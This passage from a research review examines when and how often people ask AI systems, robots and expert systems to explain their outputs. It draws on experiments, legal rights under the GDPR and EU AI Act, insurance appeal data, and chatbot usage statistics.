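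Spillner and colleagues at first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but they changed their minds when they looked at the answers. People's accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty seconds, probably because people decided quickly when a case was easy.

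They came to doubt the test instead, thinking they had hidden the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest of the fifteen cases, where everyone who took the test had already chosen the correct answer and the AI had agreed. Because there was no comparable test in a case where the AI disagreed, the 87% can't show that agreement made people read less. It does show that most people don't read every explanation closely. A few may have read the instruction and ignored it because it told them to give an answer they could see was wrong.

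The researchers suspect that people lose interest in how an AI reached its suggestion when they have no reason to question it. Their timing data fit this explanation, but to be confident, the researchers would need to vary agreement deliberately and track what people read.

Another of their figures, more relevant to hidden faults, is that participants reversed a choice the AI had just confirmed in only 0.68% of cases. Keeping the choice was usually sensible, because when a person and an AI agree, they are more often right than wrong. But when both had made the same mistake, keeping the choice meant missing the last chance to catch it. Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing what happens when an output is wrong but looks right to the person checking it.

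Disagreeing with the AI made people spend more time, but they were not very good at telling when to switch to its answer. They switched in 48% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 34% when they were right and it was wrong. Written explanations were particularly persuasive to people with no previous experience of AI, who switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. These last figures come from small subgroups and the researchers did not formally test them, but they are a reason not to assume that someone who spends longer on an explanation is checking it.

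### Wishes compared with attention

Both kinds of evidence suggest that people are less interested in explanations of outputs they expected. We can't tell how much less, because no experiment here recorded both what participants said they wanted and what they read. Most participants in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* said they would want no explanation of an expected output, but Spillner's participants still spent about half as long on advice that matched their view as on advice that didn't. They may have spent some of their time on the matching advice reading explanations they would have said they didn't want.

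The opposite mismatch, where people say they want explanations but don't read them, is probably more common. Ticking "yes" when a researcher asks whether a robot should explain itself takes little effort, but reading the explanation takes time, and people paid to complete fifteen online tasks have a reason to hurry. Users with their own money or health at stake might read more carefully, though they might also be busier.

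Both methods also make surprise easier to notice than in ordinary life. Wang and colleagues told people exactly what the robot had done, while Spillner and colleagues had their participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The traveller with the Friday flight never wrote down what she expected, so she could glance at the confirmation and miss the change. Spillner and colleagues believe that people attend more to surprising advice even when nobody records a first choice, but they admit that an expectation is hard to measure without making people form one.

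Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that believing they could get an explanation of an algorithm gave people a false sense of understanding it, even if they never looked at the explanation. That feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. If a "why" button has the same effect, a traveller who sees one beside a normal-looking booking might feel less need to press it.

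Some researchers want to fit explanations to people's expectations. Wang and colleagues designed their robot to explain itself when it detects that the user would not expect its next action. Sun and colleagues recommend that systems adjust how much they explain according to how well they have performed against expectations. Both ideas would spare people a lot of unwanted reading. But a ticket for the traveller's usual flight would look as expected even if it couldn't be changed, so a system that followed either idea would offer little or no explanation of it.

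### When the surprise is a good one

The dating experiment is the best evidence that people also want explanations of pleasant surprises. According to its abstract, detailed explanations raised trust and perceived understanding both for people who got ten matches and for those who got two. Sun told the press office that the team had expected people to take a good result at face value.

Ten matches may not have felt like good news. S. Shyam Sundar, one of Sun's co-authors, suggested that users who got more matches than they expected might think their criteria were too broad. A cheaper flight at the same time of day would be a better test of how people react to good news, because hardly anyone would see it as a criticism.

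Surprises that are neither good nor bad can also make people want to know more, as with the robot that sensibly opened the dishwasher before fetching the cups. The most likely reading of this result and Wong and Weiner's experiments on success and failure is that better-than-expected results make people curious, but less reliably than unexpected failures do.

People who want an explanation may still not ask for one. Joseph Walther, who also co-authored the dating experiment, observes that asking another person why they behaved unexpectedly can be awkward, and thinks people have no such fear of questioning a machine. But a user may have other reasons not to ask. If the assistant finds the traveller a fare far below the usual price, she may well wonder how, but not ask in case the airline has made a mistake and she draws attention to it. She still has some reason to ask, because the assistant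 may have booked the wrong month.

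## Do bad outcomes and high stakes lead people to ask?

The traveller who gets a suspiciously cheap fare has lost nothing yet, so she can easily let the matter drop. She would probably be more persistent if the assistant had cost her money, or if she were flying to a job interview.

Harm and high stakes are separate reasons to ask, and it is easy to confuse both with surprise. The cheap fare is unexpected but harmless. A result is harmful when it leaves her worse off, even if she expected it, as when she books a week before Christmas and pays a high fare. A decision has high stakes when a lot depends on it, so the flight to the interview has high stakes even if the assistant books it perfectly.

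People can usually tell how much is at stake before they know whether the system got it right. If high stakes alone led them to ask for explanations, they would question important outputs that look fine and find some hidden faults. If they ask only after something has gone wrong, they won't find those faults until the faults have caused harm.

### When a robot gets something wrong

Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 people 16 videos of robots in seven kinds of situation. Four videos showed a robot succeeding, and two showed each of the other six kinds: errors, inabilities (such as a broken wrist), clumsy or roundabout behaviour, uncertainty, breaches of social norms and unforeseen circumstances. Participants then said whether and how they would like the robot to communicate afterwards.

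People rated an explanation of why the robot had acted as it did among the top two responses in every kind of situation except success. Apologies, requests for help and other responses suited far fewer situations. There were also statistically significant differences in how necessary people thought explanations were across situations. In *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), an announcement from STAI CDT, the doctoral training centre where Wachowiak was studying, Wachowiak gave the examples of a robot that violates a social norm and one that is unsure how to carry out a request.

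People want to know what is going on when a robot hesitates over which path to take, even though it hasn't damaged anything, so harm doesn't seem to be necessary for people to ask. It is harder to tell whether harm makes them more likely to ask than surprise alone does, because a failure such as not managing to pick something up is usually both bad and unexpected. To separate the two, a study would need to show viewers videos of failures they had been told to expect.

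People apparently want a robot to explain its failure even when its movements show the cause. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) describes an online experiment in which 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that, unknown to them, was slightly out of its reach. The researchers made six versions, varying how much the robot's movements revealed about the problem and whether it shook its head. They were surprised that participants thought the robot should explain itself in every version. When it shook its head without moving its arm, some participants took the failure for a refusal and wanted to know why it had disobeyed them.

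These answers probably overstate how much people would ask. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem that one of its authors, Jakob Droste, had named the "why-not mentality" in earlier research with colleagues. Users who are offered an explanation tend to accept it, whether or not they need it, because accepting seems to have no downside. In both robot experiments, the robot would have explained unprompted, so nobody had to stop what they were doing to ask.

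Whether something has failed also affects what people want from an explanation. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), participants compared different styles of explanation. They wanted to understand how the robot thought when it behaved unexpectedly without failing, but were more interested in fixing or reprogramming it after a failure.

Someone may not need to know what caused a problem to fix it, so she may never ask. If the traveller just cancels a bad booking and makes another, the company sees only that she changed her booking, and the outdated calendar entry that caused the mistake goes uncorrected.

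### When a lot depends on the decision

The best evidence on stakes comes from *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers asked participants how important it was for an AI system to be *interpretable*, which they defined as able to explain its decisions in non-technical terms. Participants didn't learn how any particular decision had turned out, and in most of the studies they were told to answer as if the system performed accurately. This design separates the effect of stakes almost completely from the effects of surprise and harm.

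In the first study, 170 people rated twenty real uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for reviewing prisoners' parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that decided by themselves and systems that only advised a person.

Two larger surveys, designed to represent the American and British populations, gave nearly identical results. Average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68, and people rated interpretability about one and a half points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

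Parole differs from photo albums in many ways besides the stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues then varied the stakes within the same use. They wrote four versions of each of five decisions, including who gets a vaccine, whom to hire and which standby passengers get a seat. The versions combined high or low stakes with a scarce or plentiful supply of the thing being allocated. High stakes raised the rated importance of interpretability by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other. Because the researchers controlled what changed, this is good evidence that stakes by themselves make people care more about explanations. However, the study had only 84 participants, and each saw all four versions, one page at a time, so the differences were easy to notice.

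In the last two studies, participants used a slider to choose between accuracy and explainability. One end was a completely accurate AI that could not be explained at all, and the other was a completely explainable AI that was never accurate. On average, participants favoured accuracy. They favoured it more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, even though these conditions also made them value an explanation more.

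The two results are less contradictory than they sound. Someone waiting for a diagnosis wants an explanation largely because she wants the diagnosis to be right, and she would need the explanation less if she were certain that it was. Outside an experiment, she has to take the system's accuracy on trust. A company that advertises its system as very accurate may therefore persuade people to forgo explanations they would otherwise have insisted on.

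The effect of stakes on this choice was small, at 0.12 standard deviations when each person saw all the versions and 0.06 in a sample of 1,344 people who each saw one. The researchers also suspect that they slightly biased the answers by describing accuracy to participants as making fewer mistakes. The general preference for accuracy is more robust. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* found a similar view about medicine among members of citizens' juries, who had time to discuss the question. They valued explainability less in healthcare than in other fields when they had to weigh it against accuracy. Jurors who favoured explanations argued that explanations help people improve their future prospects and help humans find and correct bias.

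High stakes may also change what people ask about. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who watched videos of household robots cooking, tidying and folding clothes, or read lists of chores a robot had done while its owner was out. The largest group, 22.5%, was about details of how the robot did the task. But participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions, and they gave the highest ratings to questions about how it would cope with difficult situations and how it made sure it was acting correctly. Questions about why it had done something were rated second lowest.

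In the 2024 experiment, people had given some of their highest ratings to explanations of why the robot acted as it did. The most likely reason for the difference is that the later videos came mostly from robot makers' own demonstrations, edited to show one complete task. Viewers rarely saw a failure that needed explaining, so they worried about future failures instead.

Such questions could be useful for oversight because people can ask them without first finding a fault. A traveller who asks what her assistant does when her plans are uncertain might learn that it always buys the cheapest ticket, even when she can't change it. However, these participants were paid to write four questions about each scenario. More experienced users were also more likely to ask how the robot would handle difficult situations, while novices, who will make up most owners of household robots, asked more about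 simple facts, such as what it had just done.

### What frustrated users do instead

Deters and colleagues asked 66 people to recall times when they had needed an explanation from software they had recently used, and to say what they did then. The software was whatever people happened to use, including ordinary office programs, so the answers apply to AI only by analogy. Still, the answers have an advantage over ratings of invented scenarios because they come from people who had been trying to get something done.

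The participants reported 163 cases where they needed an explanation. In 99 of them, they didn't know how to do something with the software, and in 35 they didn't understand something it had done. The rest were about terminology, privacy and screen layout.

| What people reported doing | When unsure how to do something (99 cases) | When puzzled by what the software did (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating back and forth | 32 | 4 |
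| Cancelling the action | 24 | 4 |
| Repeating the action | 6 | 5 |
| Restarting | 1 | 5 |
| Contacting a support service | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the closest thing here to an explanation request, and it has one entry. People searched, gave up or tried again. Deters and colleagues think some people who repeated an action were using trial and error to work out why the software had produced a particular result. If so, they had a "why" question and tried to answer it by experimenting with the software.

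The rate of one case in 134 should not be applied to AI assistants, because users of much of this software had nobody to ask except a help desk, while typing "why did you do that?" to an assistant takes seconds. The researchers also sorted the answers into categories meant for automatic detection, so the counts may have missed questions to colleagues. Even so, support requests alone would have suggested that these users had almost no need for explanations.

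Participants described annoyance 47 times, anger 34 times and concern (such as a fear of doing something wrong) 30 times, but curiosity only 15 times. This differs from the laboratory research on "why" questions, where people mostly wanted to learn something. It fits better with Wong and Weiner's finding that unwelcome outcomes lead people to look for causes.

The annoyance seems to come more from the situation than from the person. In *Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) analysed an earlier survey, also using answers from 66 people. They found no significant relation between how cheerful people generally were and how many explanations they needed. People with more changeable moods reported somewhat more trouble with screen layouts, but this was one of only two significant correlations among many tests.

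### Rights to an explanation

Someone who is refused a loan or a job may have no button to press for an explanation and no assistant to question. European law gives them two formal ways to ask, which treat bad outcomes differently.

The older one is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about her. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that these are decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects on her. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this broadly, ruling that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

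A dispute over a phone contract settled what a company has to tell a customer who fails an automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing just 10 euros a month. She had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. She went to the Austrian authorities to find out why.

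The court ruled in her favour on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it applied, according to the lawyer's summary in Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Handing over a formula is neither required nor enough. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, an authority or court can examine the material in private.

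The case illustrates how surprise differs from harm and high stakes. Only ten euros a month was at stake. The refusal was unwelcome, but it baffled CK because it contradicted what she knew about her own credit. This isn't enough to infer her motives, but a customer with a bad credit record might not have questioned the same refusal.

Under the GDPR, high stakes are enough to give a person the right to ask about the logic of an automated decision, even if the decision went in their favor. A mortgage applicant whom an automated system approves has the same right as one whom it rejects.

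The second right, in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, applies when a person believes that a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and an organisation must have made it on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system on the Act's list. The list includes systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It also includes systems that manage critical infrastructure, but this right excludes them. The organisation then has to tell her what role the AI system played and explain the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even if a human made the final choice, which would often put the decision outside the GDPR's rule.

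| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Anyone subject to a covered decision | Anyone who considers that a covered decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Which decisions | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that rest on output from a listed high-risk system |
| Who must answer | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The organisation using the AI system |
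| Since when | May 2018 | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

The start date of the second right, the right to an explanation under Article 86, is less certain because the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but most rules for listed high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. *Article 113*, which sets the dates, postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already.

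Those postponed sections, however, contain the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Until they apply, an organisation could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk and that it therefore owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. Lawyers may disagree about that argument, but a rejected job applicant is unlikely to want to test it.

The newer right will rarely expose a hidden fault, even when it applies in full. Suppose a hospital's system places a patient in the middle of a waiting list when she should have been near the top. If the position seems reasonable to her, she knows of no harm and so has no reason to use the right.

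### How often people challenge a decision

Denied health insurance claims in the United States show how often people act when the outcome is bad and the stakes can be high. Appealing means challenging a decision, whereas requesting an explanation means asking only for the reasons, and some people do one without the other. Appeals still belong in the comparison because they are a formal way to raise an alarm and insurers have to count them.

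KFF, an American health policy research organisation, analysed insurers' reports for 2023. Insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied 19% of claims for in-network care. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers reversed 44% of those appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older people, insurers denied about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

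At those rates, every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials lead to 117 appeals and about 96 reversals, while 883 denials go unappealed. People presumably appeal when they think they have a strong case, and they may add documents that the insurer never saw, so it doesn't follow that 82% of the unappealed denials were also wrong. But if a fifth of them would have been reversed on appeal, a figure invented for illustration, that would be about 177 denials, nearly twice as many as were actually reversed.

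Patients appealed a far larger share of denials in Medicare Advantage than on the marketplace. Timing may explain part of the gap. A Medicare Advantage patient who is denied advance approval is still waiting for treatment, and her doctor has a reason to help, while a marketplace patient with a denied claim has often already been treated and is disputing a bill. Some marketplace denials are also for services the plan plainly doesn't cover, where an appeal would be a waste of time. Because the two groups also differ in age and in the rules they face, the comparison can't show how much the stakes contributed.

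None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from those that people made alone. They measure how often patients challenge insurers, so quoting them as the rate at which people challenge algorithms would be a mistake.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, deals with that problem for social media posts. When a platform removes a post or makes it less visible, it must tell the user why and disclose any use of automated tools in the decision. The user gets this explanation without asking and can then choose to complain, free of charge. The platform may not rely entirely on automated tools to decide the complaint. The explanation also reveals some hidden harms, since a user whose post reaches fewer readers would otherwise have little way of knowing that the platform had done anything.

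### Why people with a grievance don't ask

Some people don't ask because they don't know an automated system was involved. A phone company may say only that an application was unsuccessful, without mentioning an automated score. Others know why they were refused but don't know their rights. KFF's surveys have found that many insured Americans are unsure whether they can appeal.

People may also decide that asking isn't worth the trouble. In Liquin's experiments, people pursued answers less often when doing so took a few extra seconds of key-pressing, even when they were equally curious, and a formal request takes much longer. A customer refused by one phone company can try another that afternoon. CK wanted a reason, and according to the CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Austrian court handling her case referred it to the EU's judges in February 2022, three years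 before they answered.

High stakes can make asking harder as well as more worthwhile. A patient who has just been refused treatment may be too ill to ask, and a job applicant may fear that questioning a rejection will count against her next time. A tenant who depends on the same landlord for years may prefer to keep quiet. Participants in Nussberger's studies rated explanations of important decisions as important, but they faced none of these pressures.

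People may also not ask about a bad outcome because they think they deserved it. Imagine a man with an old unpaid debt whose bank refuses him a loan. He half expected this and blames himself, as people in Wong and Weiner's experiments tended to do after a failure. But the bank's system didn't count the old debt and rejected him because of a second one, which belongs to a stranger with the same name. The stakes are high and he can see the harm, but because he thinks he already knows the reason, he is unlikely to ask why and find the error.

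## How often do people ask when nobody prompts them?

Much of the evidence so far comes from people researchers asked about explanations. To find out how often people ask on their own, researchers have to watch them use a system that can explain itself. This research began long before chatbots, with programs whose users had to type special commands to get an explanation.

### WHY and HOW

*Expert systems*, mostly built between the 1970s and the 1990s, gave advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules drawn from human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. The doctor answered the program's questions about the patient and the laboratory results, and could stop to type WHY or HOW to ask for an explanation.

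When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN showed its reason for asking the current question. If the question was whether a bacterium could grow without oxygen, MYCIN might display the rule that bacteria with a certain shape and staining colour probably belong to a particular species if they grow without oxygen. It also showed which of the rule's conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again moved up a level, to the reason for identifying the bacterium. HOW worked in the other direction, from a conclusion down to the rules and facts behind it, so a doctor who doubted MYCIN's advice needed HOW more than WHY.

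Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program's advice if it can explain its actions. That is a reason to offer explanations, but it doesn't show that anyone will ask for them. Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care, so nobody knows how often they would have typed WHY with a patient waiting.

Later developers gave their own systems similar commands. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996), Dhaliwal and Benbasat observed that people since MYCIN had assumed such systems need explanations, without any theory of why users would use them. They suggested that use might depend on the user's expertise, the kinds of explanation available and how much the user agreed with the system. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, Dhaliwal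 and Benbasat also wanted researchers to study how much people relied on explanations when making decisions.

In *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, Mao and Benbasat (2000) recorded actual requests for explanations from novices and experienced professionals, who thought aloud while using an expert system for financial analysis in a laboratory. They asked for explanations when something in the output seemed anomalous and they had trouble making sense of it. The two groups differed in how much they used explanations and what they used them for.

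This is better evidence that surprise leads to explanation requests than any survey about a hypothetical robot, because the researchers could hear what was puzzling people when they asked. It also agrees with Deters and colleagues' finding that users of ordinary software most often reported needing an explanation when the software behaved differently from usual. But a financial analysis that reached a plausible conclusion from a wrong assumption would not puzzle people in this way. Thinking aloud may also make people notice more oddities than they would working in silence.

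### When work stops

People also seek explanations for reasons other than surprise. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed the research on expert systems and concluded that explanations matter to users when they perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or need a particular piece of knowledge to contribute to solving a problem. They also concluded that people will not use explanations that take "too much" effort to get, which Liquin's key-pressing experiments later supported. They therefore recommend making explanations specific to the situation and either showing them automatically, where they won't get in the way, or putting them behind a link.

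Gregor also links the need for explanations to cooperative problem solving, in which the person and the system work out the solution together. A doctor who has to give the system the next fact may need to know how it will be used. Someone who hands a whole task to an AI agent has no such reason to ask while the agent is working.

In *Explanations in Cooperative Problem Solving Systems*, Mastaglio and Reeves propose a broader trigger. They argue that people seek explanations when they reach an *impasse*, a point where something stops or limits their work, and they sort impasses into four categories.

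| Type of impasse | What the user might ask |
|---|---|
| Action | What should I do next? |
| Communication | Why am I seeing this instead of what I expected? |
| Motivation | Why did the system do that? |
| Curiosity | How do these two things differ? |

Mastaglio and Reeves admit that curiosity is not strictly an impasse, because the user could carry on without the answer. The other categories suggest that many explanation requests have little to do with checking the system. Someone who asks what to do next is stuck, but may be happy with everything the system has done so far. A hidden fault also doesn't stop the user from continuing. For example, a traveller whose assistant has bought a ticket she can't change can go straight on to booking a hotel.

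The two researchers had built an explanation facility for Lisp-Critic, a program that suggested improvements to programmers' code. Programmers could accept each suggestion, reject it or ask for an explanation. Many often decided without an explanation, using only the name of the rule behind the suggestion or a comparison of their own code with the suggested version. This is a reasonable way to check a small change whose effects are visible in the code, but it is less useful for a recommendation whose quality depends on facts that aren't on the screen.

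Mastaglio and Reeves drew these observations from designing systems, and they do not report how often each kind of impasse led to a question. They do explain why some people might give up asking. One computer of the period came with more than 4,000 pages of documentation, and a single query could bring up pages of text, too much to digest. Salespeople they observed in a hardware store instead gave a short explanation and added to it if the customer was still confused.

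### Software that people use every day

People may behave differently with everyday programs than with an expert system in a laboratory. In *Are explanations always important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) studied intelligent software that people already used and whose mistakes had minor consequences. They interviewed 21 people, then had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks. The diarists reported wanting an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

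People who didn't want an explanation usually expected that viewing one would take more effort than it was worth. Many also found the software understandable enough without one. If a program suggests the wrong ending to a search query, for example, the user can just keep typing, and knowing why it made that suggestion wouldn't save her any time.

The 7% measures how often the diarists needed an explanation. Some of them probably wouldn't have bothered to ask for one, and keeping a diary about software must have made them think about it more than usual, so the rate of requests for this kind of software is probably below 7%. People may ask more often when a mistake matters more, as with a medical recommendation compared with a search suggestion, or when asking takes less effort, as with a follow-up question to a chatbot compared with finding an explanation in a menu. The 7% is therefore not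 a reliable estimate for modern AI systems in general.

A user can find a program understandable without understanding it, just as people in Rozenblit and Keil's study overestimated how well they understood zippers and helicopters. Someone with the wrong idea of how a recommendation system works may be as content as someone with the right one.

### People who would rather not know

Some people turn down an explanation because of what it might reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. Their decisions affected real loans of $10,000.

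*Explanations on Mute*, an account of the research by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where Chan is an associate, describes a choice involving two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the AI had rated as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could look at the ratings, and many could also choose whether to see how the AI had arrived at them. About 80% looked at the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

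Some participants had a financial reason to follow the AI. *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by the online research library Altiorem, reports that one group received a fixed bonus of 50 cents and another received a dollar that depended on repayment. People in the second group were more likely to look at the AI's prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they knew it might involve race and gender.

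Chan then replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because the amount of reading hadn't changed. Chan interprets the result as wilful ignorance. People who learn that the AI has marked a borrower down for being Black or female have to choose between their bonus and treating the borrower fairly. Not looking at the explanation lets them take the bonus without facing that choice.

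Seeing that race and gender had contributed to a high-risk rating made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to divide the loans equally. People who chose not to see the explanation were therefore avoiding information that might well have changed their decision. Third parties seemed to disapprove of this. When they could penalise loan officers who had a stake in repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation, they imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

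This differs from a hidden fault because the loan officers had some idea of what they might find. It is closer to Prendergast's example of clients who keep quiet about a benefit they shouldn't have received. Users who profit from an AI system's error can't be relied on to look for it or report it, even if they can see an explanation with one click. The rejected borrower would have a much stronger reason to ask, but may not know that the explanation exists.

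Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness and found that people can also misjudge what an explanation is worth. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the borrower's two-year gap in employment was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate.

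This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the AI had labelled the loan high risk because of the gap, which participants now knew was harmless, they could discount the label. If the gap wasn't the reason, the label might still be right. They needed the explanation to find out which was true. Yet the amount they would pay for it fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

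The traveller with the afternoon flight is in much the same position. She knows she cancelled her dentist's appointment, but she has no reason to connect it with her flight until she sees the explanation, so she may not think it worth asking.

Chan's figure of 45% probably overstates how often people would ask without prompting, since the experiment offered them the choice. Loan officers might also ask more or less often than participants working for small bonuses, because they have their jobs and legal duties to consider. The comparison between the two payment groups is stronger evidence than the overall rate because Chan assigned people to the groups at random.

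Paying people more can make them more careful. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, paid people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly with an AI's help. Those offered 50 cents relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They earned money by being right, whereas some of Chan's participants earned it when a borrower repaid. Questioning the AI could therefore earn people more in the maze experiment only if it improved their answers, but it could cost them money in the loan experiment if it led them to treat the borrowers equally.

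### What people type to chatbots

Chatbots have made it much easier to ask for a reason, because a user can type the question into the box she is already using and nobody has to design a special command for it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) counts how often people do something like this. Anthropic sampled 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges between user and chatbot. It used a Claude model to judge whether each conversation contained any of eleven behaviours that it associates with using AI well.

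Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations, but it isn't entirely clear what this includes. Anthropic describes the behaviour in its chart as questioning "when AI reasoning doesn't hold up", but in its text as asking the model to explain its rationale. Under the chart's description, a user who writes "that can't be right" would count without having asked for an explanation, and a user who asks for the reasons behind a sensible answer would not count. The 15.8% therefore only approximates the rate of explanation requests, and could be too high or too low.

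The 15.8% figure is also a share of conversations, not answers. If a typical conversation contained ten answers and users who questioned Claude did so once, users would have questioned only 1.6% of its answers. (The ten is invented, since Anthropic does not report the number of answers per conversation.) The sample also leaves out short chats, such as greetings and test messages. Anthropic checked 200 of the excluded chats and found that none qualified for any of the eleven behaviours, so the rate across all conversations would be lower than 15.8%.

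People asked much more often in some kinds of conversation than in others. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Conversations | Number | Share with questioning | Approximate number with questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| User refined the work | 8,424 | 17.9% | 1,510 |
| User did not refine the work | 1,406 | 3.2% | 45 |
| Claude made a document, code or tool | 1,209 | 13.0% | 160 |
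| Claude made none of these | 8,621 | 16.2% | 1,400 |

Questioning was 5.6 times as likely in conversations where users refined the work, meaning that they built on an earlier answer instead of accepting it and moving on. Of roughly 1,550 conversations with any questioning, only about 45 included no refining.

Anthropic recommends that people stay in the conversation and push back, but acknowledges that its data can't show whether refining work leads people to question it. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* raises the possibility that complex tasks require more of both. Longer conversations also give users more chances to ask questions, and users who dislike an answer have reason both to question it and to request changes. Dissatisfaction may well explain a good part of the difference, although Anthropic did not measure it.

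The 3.2% is the more worrying figure for user-triggered oversight because it means that people who take an answer and move on hardly ever ask about the reasoning first. Many of those answers were presumably fine, and some users probably checked them silently against what they already knew. But this group would also include the few answers that were wrong and looked right, and the logs don't show how many there were.

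### Finished-looking work

Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 13% of conversations where it produced something such as a document, code or an interactive tool. That was 3.1 percentage points, or about a fifth, lower than the rate in other conversations. ThePrint, an Indian news site, mistook the gap for the rate and reported that only 3.1% of users were likely to question what the AI had made.

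A gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance in such a large sample. It is also surprising, because people normally question Claude more when they refine their work, and they did so in 94.1% of the conversations where Claude made something, compared with 84.5% of the others. If people had questioned Claude at the usual rates for conversations with and without refinement, about 17% of the conversations where it made something would have included questioning. Only 13% did, so the raw gap of 3.1 points may understate the difference.

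Users clarified their goal more often in these conversations than in the others (64% against 49.3%). But they checked facts less often (5.5% against 9.2%) and were less likely to point out that Claude might be missing context (15.8% against 21%).

Anthropic offers three possible reasons. People may treat polished work as finished. They may also be doing tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing a screen. Or they may be checking the work where Anthropic can't see it, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

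People may be especially likely to check elsewhere when Claude has written code. A programmer who wants to know whether a program works will usually learn more by running it than by asking why Claude wrote it that way. But running a program mainly reveals visible faults, such as a crash or an obviously wrong total. A payroll program that applies last year's tax rate will still run, and the programmer may not discover the mistake until an employee complains. Asking Claude which rate it used, and why, could reveal the problem sooner.

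The users in this sample probably differ from the wider public. Anthropic thinks they are likely to be early adopters who are comfortable with AI. Such people may be more aware than most people that they can challenge an answer, or they may trust the system more and so challenge it less.

### Watching an agent work

An AI agent can make many decisions before its user sees a result, so the user has more to ask about and is less sure where to start. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, first watched eight people work with an experimental agent in Microsoft Excel. Participants were often unsure what to examine, and all eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest other ways of checking the output. Some couldn't tell from the explanations beside each step why the agent had chosen one option over another, and three wanted to ask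 follow-up questions.

The researchers then built PISTA, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows what it did and why, along with the formula and cells involved. The user can ask about the step, edit it or let the agent continue. Because people had struggled to think of questions, PISTA also suggests some.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used PISTA and an ordinary agent on spreadsheet tasks designed to take no more than 15 minutes. Ten of them (62%) used PISTA's explanation feature at least once. The average was 1.23 uses per session. With so few participants, the share among similar people could plausibly be from about 35% to 85%.

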